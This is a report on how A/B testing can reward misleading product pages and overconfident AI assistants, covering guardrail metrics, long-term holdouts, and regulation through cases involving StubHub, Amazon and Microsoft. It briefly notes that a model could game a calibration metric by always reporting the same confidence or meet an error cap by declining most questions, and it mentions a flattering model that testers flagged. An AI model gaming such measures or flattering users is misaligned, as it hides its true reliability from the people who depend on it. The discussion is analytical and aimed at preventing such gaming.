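This model is right 65% of the time, so it could cut its calibration error to zero by reporting 65% confidence in every answer. Users then couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check. A limit on wrong answers has a similar loophole, since a model can meet it by declining most questions. A sensible guardrail would cap wrong answers and also require a minimum share of correct ones. The developer would need to keep the test questions out of the model's training data.

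OpenAI sharply cut its hallucination rate, which suggests that developers could meet such a guardrail. It is less clear whether meeting the guardrail would give users a more accurate idea of what the model can do.

### Google's long experiments on advertising

Some harms appear only after people have used a product for months. A company can measure them by keeping a holdout, a group of users who stay on an old version. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps one group away from all the changes it tests, so that it can measure their combined effect over time.

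Google published an unusually detailed account of how to measure slow changes in behavior in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). It wanted to know whether bad search ads teach people to ignore ads in general, which it calls "ads blindness", and whether good ads do the opposite. Google found that running an A/B test for longer did not answer the question, because the immediate effect of changing the ads was often much larger than the slow change in people's habits. The immediate effect also varied with the seasons and with other updates to the search engine.

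Their first solution was to add a second stage. One group saw the changed ads, typically for about three months, while the other saw the usual ones. Google then showed both groups the same ads. If the first group still clicked less, the difference had to come from what its members had learned earlier.

This method gives no results until the main stage is over, so Google ran another experiment alongside it. Each day it picked a new random set of browsers from a large pool that otherwise saw the usual ads, and showed them the changed ads for that day only. It compared these newcomers with people who had been seeing the changed ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of page on the same day, so a difference in clicks again reflected learning.

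Hohnhold and colleagues used this design to follow ten changes to Google's ad system. People's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, roughly along the curve

$$L(t) = L_\infty\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right),$$

where *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the final effect and *λ* is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten changes. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove the learning. Quality meant how relevant an ad was and how good the page behind it was.

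Google used these results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. It also cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. An internal document from Google (2023), which the US Justice Department published with redactions, describes using a model of user blindness to vet small changes and decide whether to adjust individual launches.

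Google forecast that showing fewer mobile ads would increase its revenue in the long run. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017) points out that Google's paper doesn't report how much of the benefit came from people using the search engine more and how much from people paying more attention to ads.

Google left page design changes out of its ads model because they were much harder to predict, and the wording of a sign-up page is more like a design change than an ad. A tax company therefore can't use Google's model, but it could copy the experiment. It could give one group an overconfident assistant and another group a candid one for three months, then give everyone the candid one. If the first group then trusted the assistant less or used it less often than the second, the difference would measure the damage from overconfidence. The company would find no damage if users had never noticed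 the mistakes.

Like ordinary A/B tests, Google's designs miss the effect of word of mouth because it reaches both arms. Gwern, who runs a personal website, avoided this problem by switching banner ads on or off for the whole site in random two-day blocks between January and October 2017. Showing ads to every visitor would have reduced total traffic by an estimated 14%. Reputations take longer than two days to change, so a subscription company would have to use different pages in different regions for months. With only a few dozen regions to compare, the result would be much less precise than that of an ordinary A/B test.

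Long experiments have their own problems, including unstable cookies (the small files that websites use to recognize a browser) and survivorship bias, which Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn about in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*. Survivorship bias matters more for AI companies, which rely less on cookies because their customers usually log in. If disappointed users leave, those who remain look satisfied. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) shows how clicks per active user can hold steady while total use declines. The company should keep counting everyone it assigned to each arm, including those who leave.

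### Short-term substitutes for long-term results

Companies can't wait a year before every launch, so they use short-term proxies, which are early measurements they expect to predict later ones. The simplest proxy for the number of subscribers in six months is the number after two weeks.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked proxies of this kind at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But the proxy identified only 65% of the changes that the 63-day data would have supported launching. Overall agreement was probably high because in many tests neither measurement found an effect.

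For most changes, a proxy at least moves in the same direction as the long-term outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most of them thought that benefits rarely turn into harms over time, but they named some exceptions, including changes to content quality and aggressive charging in games.

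Those exceptions closely resemble the choice between candor and flattery. Facebook removed some of its protections against low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, viewing time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

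A two-week test can also make a slow effect look negligible. Participants in the workshop said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows the kind of curve Google found, only 28% of it is visible after two weeks, and about 88% after three months.

Proxies also become less reliable once teams optimize for them. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company that finds that people active after seven days tend to be active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification on the seventh day, which would raise seven-day activity without making anyone more loyal.

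A proxy that works for one kind of change may fail for another, so a company can't assume that a measure it validated on page layouts will work for disclaimers. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a method for scoring the reliability of an existing proxy and finding the groups of users for whom it fails. The company still needs some long experiments to check the proxy against. Companies usually stop tests that start badly, so they have little evidence on changes that do harm at first and help later, as an honest page may.

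### Why a floor is safer than a weight

Having measured how many buyers are misled, the company must decide how much this should count. It could include the figure in a combined score:

$$\text{score} = g - w \times m$$

where *g* is the percentage growth in sign-ups, *m* is the rise in the share of subscribers who are misled, in percentage points, and *w* is the weight. In the first worked example, replacing the honest page with the vague one raises sign-ups by 43% and the misled share by 30 points. With a weight of 2, the score is 43 − 60 = −17, and the vague page loses. With a weight of 1, it scores 13 and wins.

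A manager who needs more growth can therefore argue for a lower weight, which sounds like a technical adjustment. Even at a weight of 2, the vague page would win if it raised sign-ups by more than 60%. With a fixed floor, such as requiring that 80% of new subscribers know the main terms, extra sign-ups can't make up for a page that falls short, so the company would have to lower the floor openly.

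Spotify uses a written rule with similar protections. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule, which recommends launching a change only if at least one success metric improves, every guardrail metric stays within a set margin, and the change passes checks for other damage and for faults in the experiment. The paper's example guardrail is time spent on podcasts, and the paper doesn't show Spotify using the rule to protect honesty.

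Spotify's rule requires evidence that a guardrail metric has stayed within its margin. This matters when a survey gets few replies. Suppose regret rises from 4% to 5%, with 500 answers in each arm. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so a rule that blocks only statistically significant harm would let the new page through. The page would fail Spotify's rule with a one-point margin, because the survey can't rule out a larger increase.

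But a margin measured from the current version can still let standards slip. If 88% of subscribers understand the terms and each launch may lower that by one point, eight launches can bring it down to 80% and another eight to 72%, even if every launch passes. A fixed floor of 80% would prevent the second drop. The same problem arises when a new model is compared with one that is already too flattering, as GPT-4o was before HH.

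Floors are blunt. A page that scores 79% fails even if it would bring a useful product to thousands more people, and a team whose page scores 81% has no reason to improve it. The company could give extra credit for scores above the floor.

Having many guardrails creates another problem, because harmless changes sometimes fail by bad luck. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all of them is

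$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%.$$

Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by making each test more sensitive. With one success metric and three guardrails, keeping the overall chance at 80% means designing each test for about 95%. The 16 in the sample-size rule then becomes about 26, which raises the required sample from 6,900 answers to roughly 11,200. Two or three well-chosen honesty guardrails are therefore more practical than ten.

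### Starting again from a clear page

A floor for new versions does not fix an existing page that already falls below it, because the company can keep the old page. Amazon's staff called the accumulated problem "clarity debt".

To stop honest pages from losing, the company would first write down what subscribers must understand and have designers produce several pages. It would discard any that fail a comprehension check and make the best remaining page its new control, even if that page gets fewer sign-ups than the old one. Managers would also have to lower the sales target, or the clear page would look like a failure from its first day. After that, only pages that pass the comprehension check could enter an A/B test.

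Testing then favors honesty. Designers can still compete for sign-ups, but only by stating the facts more attractively, such as by replacing a vague warning with a specific one. In the earlier example of 40 small changes, the team would launch the four that improved the offer, reject the four that obscured the terms, and report growth of about 8% instead of 17%.

The financial company that redrafts its communications already does part of this. The full procedure remains a proposal, although Amazon's settlement now requires its sign-up pages to meet certain standards regardless of test results. A team could still gradually lower the standard through changes too small for a survey to detect, so the company should compare the whole page with a saved copy of the original every few months.

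### Who can stop a launch?

Someone needs the authority to enforce the floor. At Amazon, a division judged by its subscriber numbers controlled the sign-up pages. A company can avoid this by giving each honesty guardrail to a manager whose pay doesn't depend on sign-ups. The FCA found that some financial companies had made a senior person responsible for customers' understanding, while in others it was unclear who made the decisions.

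The company should also write its launch criteria before the test begins. Otherwise, a team that likes the sign-up figures can decide afterwards that the regret figures don't matter. An experimentation system can make some guardrails compulsory and let each team choose its own measure of success. The tax company's rules might look like this, with invented limits:

| Measure | When | Rule | Evidence so far |
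|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | Before the first charge | At least 80% know the price, renewal terms and main limit | In use at some financial companies; clearer pages raised scores in experiments |
| Refunds, early cancellations and unused accounts | 90 days after sign-up | No more than 5% of subscribers | Lack of use accompanied unwanted subscriptions in the newspaper experiment |
| Expected and graded accuracy | At sign-up and a month later | Within one answer in ten | Measured in research; only proposed as a launch rule |
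| Wrong answers and calibration | Before a model's release | At most 10% wrong, at least 70% right and a calibration error below five points | Developers can measure both; the benefit to users' understanding is untested |
| Holdout | Three months to a year | Reconsider the launch if the holdout does better | Tested on ads and content ranking, but not on statements of an AI product's limits |

Some problems will escape every measure on the list, as OpenAI's testers showed when they sensed something was wrong with HH. A company can give such testers a veto over each new version. They would try it and write down any objections before seeing the A/B test results, so that good numbers don't sway them. Only a named executive could overrule them, and would have to explain why in writing. Testers can be wrong, so the company should later compare their objections with the results from its holdout.

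OpenAI has promised something similar but has published no results. GrowthBook's *Dark Patterns in A/B Testing* argues that better metrics are more practical than ethics committees, which are likely to be cut when money is short. GrowthBook sells A/B testing software, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A company short of money can also drop an inconvenient metric.

A veto can keep a flattering model or a vague page from replacing a better one, but it can't remove a vague page already in use. Amazon's researchers would have needed the power to launch the clear page and keep it up while sign-ups fell.

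## What can law and outside oversight do?

Even a manager with the power to keep a clear page up has to think about competitors. In January 2014, StubHub began including fees in every price it showed, while rival ticket sites kept adding them at checkout. It stopped in 2015, the year its own experiment showed that full prices were costing it about 17% of its revenue. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the FTC dates the reversal to August, the month of the experiment, and says StubHub was at a disadvantage against sellers that hid their fees.

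Suppose two ticket sites sell the same seat for $100 plus a $25 fee. The honest site lists it at $125 and the other lists it at $100. A fan who compares the listings clicks on the lower price and pays $125 anyway, so the honest site loses a sale without the fan saving any money. The honest site can't solve this by rewording its page, because the misleading price is on the other site.

### A rule for every seller

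StubHub therefore had good reason to want regulation, and it wrote in comments to the FTC that "federal legislation or rulemaking is necessary" to introduce full prices fairly across the industry. The FTC's fees rule took effect on May 12, 2025. Anyone who displays a price for a live-event ticket in the United States must now include all mandatory fees and make that total more prominent than any other price.

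StubHub's chief executive, Eric Baker, told CNBC in September 2025 that he expected the rule to reduce sales once, by about 10%, as similar state rules had done. In the interview, reprinted as Newsio's *StubHub CEO says recent change to all-in ticket prices will dent revenue*, he also said that a company showing full prices on its own would "end up with a problem". Two months later, his finance chief, Connie James, told investors on a call that full prices had made visitors less likely to buy. She estimated a one-time 10% effect on the size of the North American resale market, according to Fintool's transcript, *StubHub* (2025).

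After a "one-time" drop, sales can return to their old growth rate and still stay below where they would have been. In a hypothetical market that sells $100 million of tickets this year and grows by 10% a year, sales without the rule would be $110 million next year and $121 million the year after. If showing full prices cuts sales by 10%, they would be $99 million and then $108.9 million. Growth is back to 10% in the second year, but sales are still 10% lower than they would have been without the rule. Some of the missing buyers have decided that the ticket isn't worth its real price, and the rule is meant to let them make that decision.

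The 10% estimate is smaller than the 17% of revenue StubHub lost in its 2015 experiment. The two figures are hard to compare, because the 17% comes from a randomized experiment on a single site and the 10% is a company's estimate for a whole market ten years later. Still, a smaller loss would make sense if some of the people who left StubHub in 2015 went to sites with lower advertised prices, since under the rule they would find full prices there too.

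In StubHub's *FY2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Baker reported that ticket sales rose 6% to $9.2 billion in the year of the change and that the company had reached about half of the North American resale market. The largest seller could therefore show full prices and still grow once its rivals had to show them too. StubHub had also spent heavily to win customers and had kept a smaller share of each sale, so the growth isn't evidence that full prices attract buyers.

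### "Lowest lead-in price wins"

A rule that applies to every company also creates an opportunity for whichever one complies last. The FTC alleges that StubHub planned from the start to miss the deadline. Under an internal plan, the company would switch to full prices in stages over two days, starting after the rule took effect and ending with National Football League tickets. The league was due to publish its schedule on May 14, which the plan described as "a 99th percentile traffic event for us".

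On that day, according to the FTC, StubHub listed a seat at a Dallas Cowboys game for $236 on the first two screens that showed a price. The third screen added $59 in fees on a separate line, with no total. An FTC official sent the company a warning letter the same day, citing a news report about its football listings (Viswanathan, 2025). StubHub had fixed the problem by the next day, as the FTC's chairman acknowledged in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026).

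The FTC also quotes a June 2025 StubHub document that looked back on the change. The document said business rose at first because competitors were already showing full prices and StubHub was not. It predicted that StubHub would lose sales or market share afterwards because "Lowest lead-in price wins."

That document is good evidence of what StubHub learned, but weaker evidence of what it intended in May. Companies often release large changes in stages for technical reasons, but the FTC had published the final rule in January, so StubHub had four months to schedule the work. Baker said publicly that his company had long advocated full prices and that everyone was happier with a level playing field. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* settled the case, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

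StubHub agreed to pay $10 million, which Ferguson describes as refunds of the fees it collected from May 12 to 14. That is probably much more than it gained by hiding them. If showing fees late raised its revenue by 21%, as in the 2015 experiment, the gain was $21 out of every $121 it took in fees, or about 17%. Refunding all the fees would cost almost six times that gain. A company that expected this penalty would still profit on average from hiding fees if its chance of being caught were below 17%. The break-even chance would be higher if StubHub gained more than 21%, which is possible because its rivals had already raised their advertised prices.

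The rule is unusually easy to enforce because anyone can compare the first price on a ticket site with the last, as a reporter apparently did. But it covers only live events and short-term lodging, and it doesn't address other sales pressure. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub in 2024 over a countdown clock as well as its hidden fees, and a page that shows an accurate total can still use such a clock to hurry people.

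### Requiring disclosure

The fees rule is one kind of mandatory disclosure. Lawmakers can also ban deceptive designs, make companies prove that customers understand what they buy, or open companies' experiments to inspection.

The US subscription law under which the FTC sued Amazon also applies to automatically renewing AI subscriptions sold online. A company selling a tax assistant this way must state the price and renewal terms before it takes a customer's card details. It is less certain whether the company must also say that the assistant can't handle business income, because that is a limit of the product and not a charge.

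A disclosure that the law requires has to appear in both arms of an A/B test, so the test can't remove it, but it can still make the disclosure less effective. The company may test the notice's color, its position and the size of the picture beside it, and keep whatever brings in the most sign-ups. After a year, the page may carry the version of the notice that the fewest people read. The FTC guards against this for prices by requiring the total price to be the most prominent price shown, but prominence is much easier to define for a number than for a warning.

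The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This does little for someone who has deliberately opened a chatbot, and a similar label did not protect people from bad advice in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. From December 2027, developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, will also have to supply instructions that state how accurate the systems are. These instructions go to the businesses that use the systems, not to the people they affect.

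A disclosure law also needs someone to enforce it. Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, writes that the FTC pursues a few dozen cases a year, while reports of online fraud rose from 181,297 in 2019 to 358,882 in 2023. He concludes that the United States already has adequate laws against online deception but lacks the capacity to apply them. He would rely more on private lawsuits and have the FTC concentrate on companies that customers can't easily sue, for example because each customer loses only a few dollars or has agreed to private arbitration.

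His argument fits outright fraud better than it fits a vague sign-up page. A scam is illegal under almost any consumer law, so more enforcement would help. But it isn't obvious that a company breaks the law by leaving out a limit that matters to one customer in five, and a larger FTC staff wouldn't settle the question.

### Banning deceptive designs

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This wording covers tricks that nobody has invented yet, which matters when software can generate and test new ones every week. A list of banned designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, would be clearer but would soon be out of date.

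The article covers fewer AI products than its wording suggests. It applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, and a chatbot that answers one person in private does not obviously qualify. It also does not apply where the EU's older laws on unfair commercial practices and personal data do, and those laws already cover most sales to consumers.

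The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal more directly with dark patterns and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It planned to publish a proposal in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for some time.

In the United States, a broad ban can also conflict with the Constitution. Arkansas passed a law against social media features that companies know can have harmful effects. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). When a rule depends on what a company knows, the company can also avoid breaking it by not finding out whether its features cause harm.

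Bans work best on designs that no honest company needs, such as fake countdown timers. Omissions are harder to ban because every page leaves out most facts about a product, so someone has to decide which ones customers need.

### Proof that customers understand

Lauren Willis, who warned that algorithms optimized for profit would learn to deceive, had proposed a different approach in a 2015 article, *Performance-Based Consumer Law*. A company would have to show, through independent testing of its actual customers, that enough of them understood the important facts about what they had bought. Regulators would no longer prescribe what a page must say.

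This turns the comprehension check from the last section into a legal duty. A company that can sell a subscription only if 80% of subscribers understand the renewal terms has a reason to A/B test which wording explains them best. The approach would also answer Amazon's complaint that the law never told it which fonts and colors to use, because the company could choose any design that passed the check.

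The testing need not be expensive. Suppose the tester questions 400 randomly chosen subscribers, and 85% know the terms. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the result is nearly three standard errors above an 80% floor. Checking one page against a fixed standard takes only a few hundred answers, whereas comparing two pages takes thousands because the difference between them is small. A start-up with 300 customers would still find this a burden, and a regulator could exempt the company until it grew.

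Deciding what counts as understanding an AI product would be harder. A question about the subscription price has one right answer, but the answer to "How often is this assistant wrong about tax?" depends on the kind of user and changes with every new model. A regulator could instead ask about known limits, such as whether the assistant handles business income, but the company knows those limits best and might suggest easy questions. Willis also suggested testing whether products suit the customers who buy them, which may work better here. An examiner could check how many of the tax assistant's subscribers have income it can't handle, without asking them anything about the page.

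A test of customers' understanding can also count against a good product. Many people benefit from a pension or an antivirus program that they could not describe. If the company had to turn them away or teach them first, some would go without something useful. The standard should therefore cover only the few facts that would change a customer's decision.

### Access to experiments

Even the Amazon lawsuit left most of the company's test results secret. Laws could make such records easier to obtain.

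Under its settlement with the FTC, Credit Karma must keep records of its market research and user testing, including A/B tests, surveys, interviews, eye-tracking studies and recordings of people using the site. Investigators who suspect another misleading claim can then ask which wordings the company tried and what the results were. But Credit Karma does not have to publish the records, and it has this duty only because the FTC had already accused it of deception.

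Such records could help customers as well as regulators. Dickinson describes companies whose pages vary and change so fast that customers struggle to sue as a group, because they can't show that they all saw the same thing. A/B testing creates this problem, but the software has to record which arm each visitor was in, so a company that keeps those logs can identify who saw the misleading version.

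The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) goes further by requiring a social media platform to describe on its website every product experiment it has run on 1,000 or more users. The platform must also report how each version affected users' viewing of certain content, such as posts that they consider low quality or that break the platform's rules.

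That threshold is low, since large companies routinely test on far more than 1,000 people. But the results that must be reported are narrow. A platform that tested two subscription pages would have to describe the experiment but not say which page sold more or how many buyers had understood the page they saw. The law would almost certainly not apply to a company that sells only a chatbot, because it is not a social media platform.

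The requirements took effect in July 2025, according to the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*. NetChoice, a trade group that represents Google, Meta and Snap, sued, arguing that the law forces companies to speak, exposes their trade secrets and demands data about users all over the world. Minnesota agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until a judge rules on the group's request to block it, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law*. Both sides were due to finish their written arguments in January 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed.

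The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, passed in 2026, leaves the requirement on experiments unchanged and adds a duty to explain how platforms estimate users' ages. The new provisions take effect in July 2027, according to *Social Media Platforms; Minor Account Requirements* (Davis, 2026), a summary for the state's House of Representatives.

NetChoice compares platforms' algorithms to a newspaper's editorial decisions. But in an August 2026 ruling on a California law about children's feeds, a federal judge there held that the systems that rank personalized feeds express no message of their own, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors' feeds are not protected* (2026). That ruling doesn't settle the Minnesota case, because California was restricting what platforms do, while Minnesota wants them to publish information. A company might object to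 that even if its algorithm isn't speech.

The trade secret argument is stronger for product tests. A competitor could learn a lot from a public list of everything OpenAI or Anthropic has tried on its customers. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring companies to give the results to a regulator in confidence, though researchers and customers would then have to trust the regulator to use them.

The DETOUR Act, a US Senate bill, would have combined several of these ideas. The 2023 version covered online companies with more than 100 million users, according to BillTrack50 (2023). It would have prohibited manipulative interfaces and required users' informed consent for behavioral experiments. Companies would have had to disclose their experiments to users and the public at least every 90 days and set up internal review boards to oversee them, according to Senator Warner's office (2023). An earlier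 draft published by Senator Warner's office gave companies that found they had not obtained proper consent two business days to get it before they had to delete the data or stop the experiment. The bill died in January 2025 without a vote in either chamber.

Its consent requirement could have hurt honest companies too. To learn whether a clearer warning helps people, a team needs to see how ordinary visitors react. If it can test only people who have agreed to take part in an experiment, its results will come from unusually willing visitors who know that someone is watching. Disclosing the experiment afterward would avoid this problem.

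### Microsoft's hidden third option

An Australian case shows how these tools might apply to an AI product. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions, which include Word and Excel, and raised the price. The annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179, according to Capital Brief's *ACCC takes Microsoft to court for misleading 2.7m Microsoft 365 subscribers*.

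The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers that they had to accept Copilot and a higher price or cancel. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, there was a third choice, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, which customers found out about only after they had begun to cancel. Verdict reported that the ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, alleged that Microsoft deliberately left out the Classic plan to keep more people on the expensive plans.

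Microsoft responded by telling customers in writing that they could keep their current subscription or switch to the Classic plan and receive a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Britain's competition regulator opened its own investigation into the price rise in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

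The information at issue was the existence of a cheaper product, Classic, rather than a cost or a flaw. If all 2.7 million subscribers had chosen Classic, Microsoft would have given up between A$108 million and A$135 million a year. The real figure would be lower, because some people want Copilot and others never change their plans. Nothing public shows that Microsoft ran an A/B test on these messages, but if the company judged them by revenue, an email that mentioned Classic would very likely have done worse than one that didn't.

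A disclosure rule could fix this by requiring any notice of a price rise to list every plan the customer can switch to. A ban on deceptive design would probably cover it too, but the regulator would have to argue about what the emails implied. Under Willis's approach, an examiner could ask renewing customers whether they could keep Word and Excel at the old price. If most of them said no, the company would fail the test, whatever it had intended. If Microsoft had to keep records of its tests, investigators could see whether it had ever tried a message that mentioned the third option.

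The ACCC relied heavily on customer complaints and Reddit discussions. That worked because people could eventually discover the Classic plan by clicking "cancel" and then tell others. Doing so would not have shown them whether Copilot's answers were consistently overconfident.

### Claims about safety

Claims about how an AI system behaves are harder to police than claims about its price. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida had sued in June. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

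The states will need to show what customers understood by "safe", how often the chatbot caused harm and perhaps what OpenAI knew, because no one can check a claim of safety by comparing two screens. Internal tests could help the states with all of these, and they could also help OpenAI if they show that it found problems and dealt with them. Some of the useful evidence will be outside A/B tests, since the warning about HH came from employees who had talked with the model.

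AI companies have recently begun to give access to outside assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. An assessor with that access might well be able to look up an A/B test. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Each organization works within a scope agreed with the company, so its access to product tests depends on that agreement.

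These assessors also specialize in whether models are dangerous or evade human control, so a sign-up page that hides a usage limit would reasonably be low on their list. Both companies can remove some confidential material from what the assessors publish. Someone with experience in consumer protection could do this job better if the company let her see how it chose the wording on its pages and which versions it rejected.

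### Would companies stop testing?

The FTC used Credit Karma's and Amazon's own research as evidence against them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise other companies to do less research, or to run it through the legal department to keep it confidential.

Companies are unlikely to give up A/B testing just to avoid creating a record, because a single winning change, like Bing's longer ad headlines, can be worth so much. They are more likely to drop research that has no immediate payoff, such as asking new subscribers whether they know that the plan renews. A company that stopped asking would still learn which page sells best, but it would no longer learn whom the page misleads. Badly designed liability could therefore discourage the measurements that protect honest pages.

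Ignorance is a weaker defense than it seems, though, because US law does not require an intent to mislead. Knowledge matters more for penalties, since the FTC can seek fines from a company that knowingly breaks one of its rules, but a company can meet that standard if it should have known. A company that runs hundreds of tests on a page's wording and never asks what customers understand by it would have trouble claiming that it could not have known.

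Legal privilege also has limits. It protects communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A dashboard that product managers use routinely isn't privileged just because a lawyer also gets a copy. A survey of confused customers that a lawyer commissions to prepare for a lawsuit may well be protected, so the risk of secrecy is again greatest for research on what customers understand.

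The most direct remedy is to require every large seller of subscriptions to test whether its customers understand the terms. A company then couldn't protect itself by not doing the research, and it could hardly describe a test the law requires as private legal advice. Lawmakers could also reverse the burden of proof, so that a company has to show its customers understood the terms. Research could then help the company's defense as well as hurt it.

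Where testing stays voluntary, a regulator could promise not to increase a company's penalty because of a test finding if the company fixes the problem within, say, 90 days. Customers would still get their money back. The promise would have given Amazon's managers a reason to act on their staff's first memo about accidental sign-ups, because the memo would have become damaging once the deadline passed. A company could make a cosmetic change and call it a fix, so it should have to question a new group of customers and show that fewer of them are confused.
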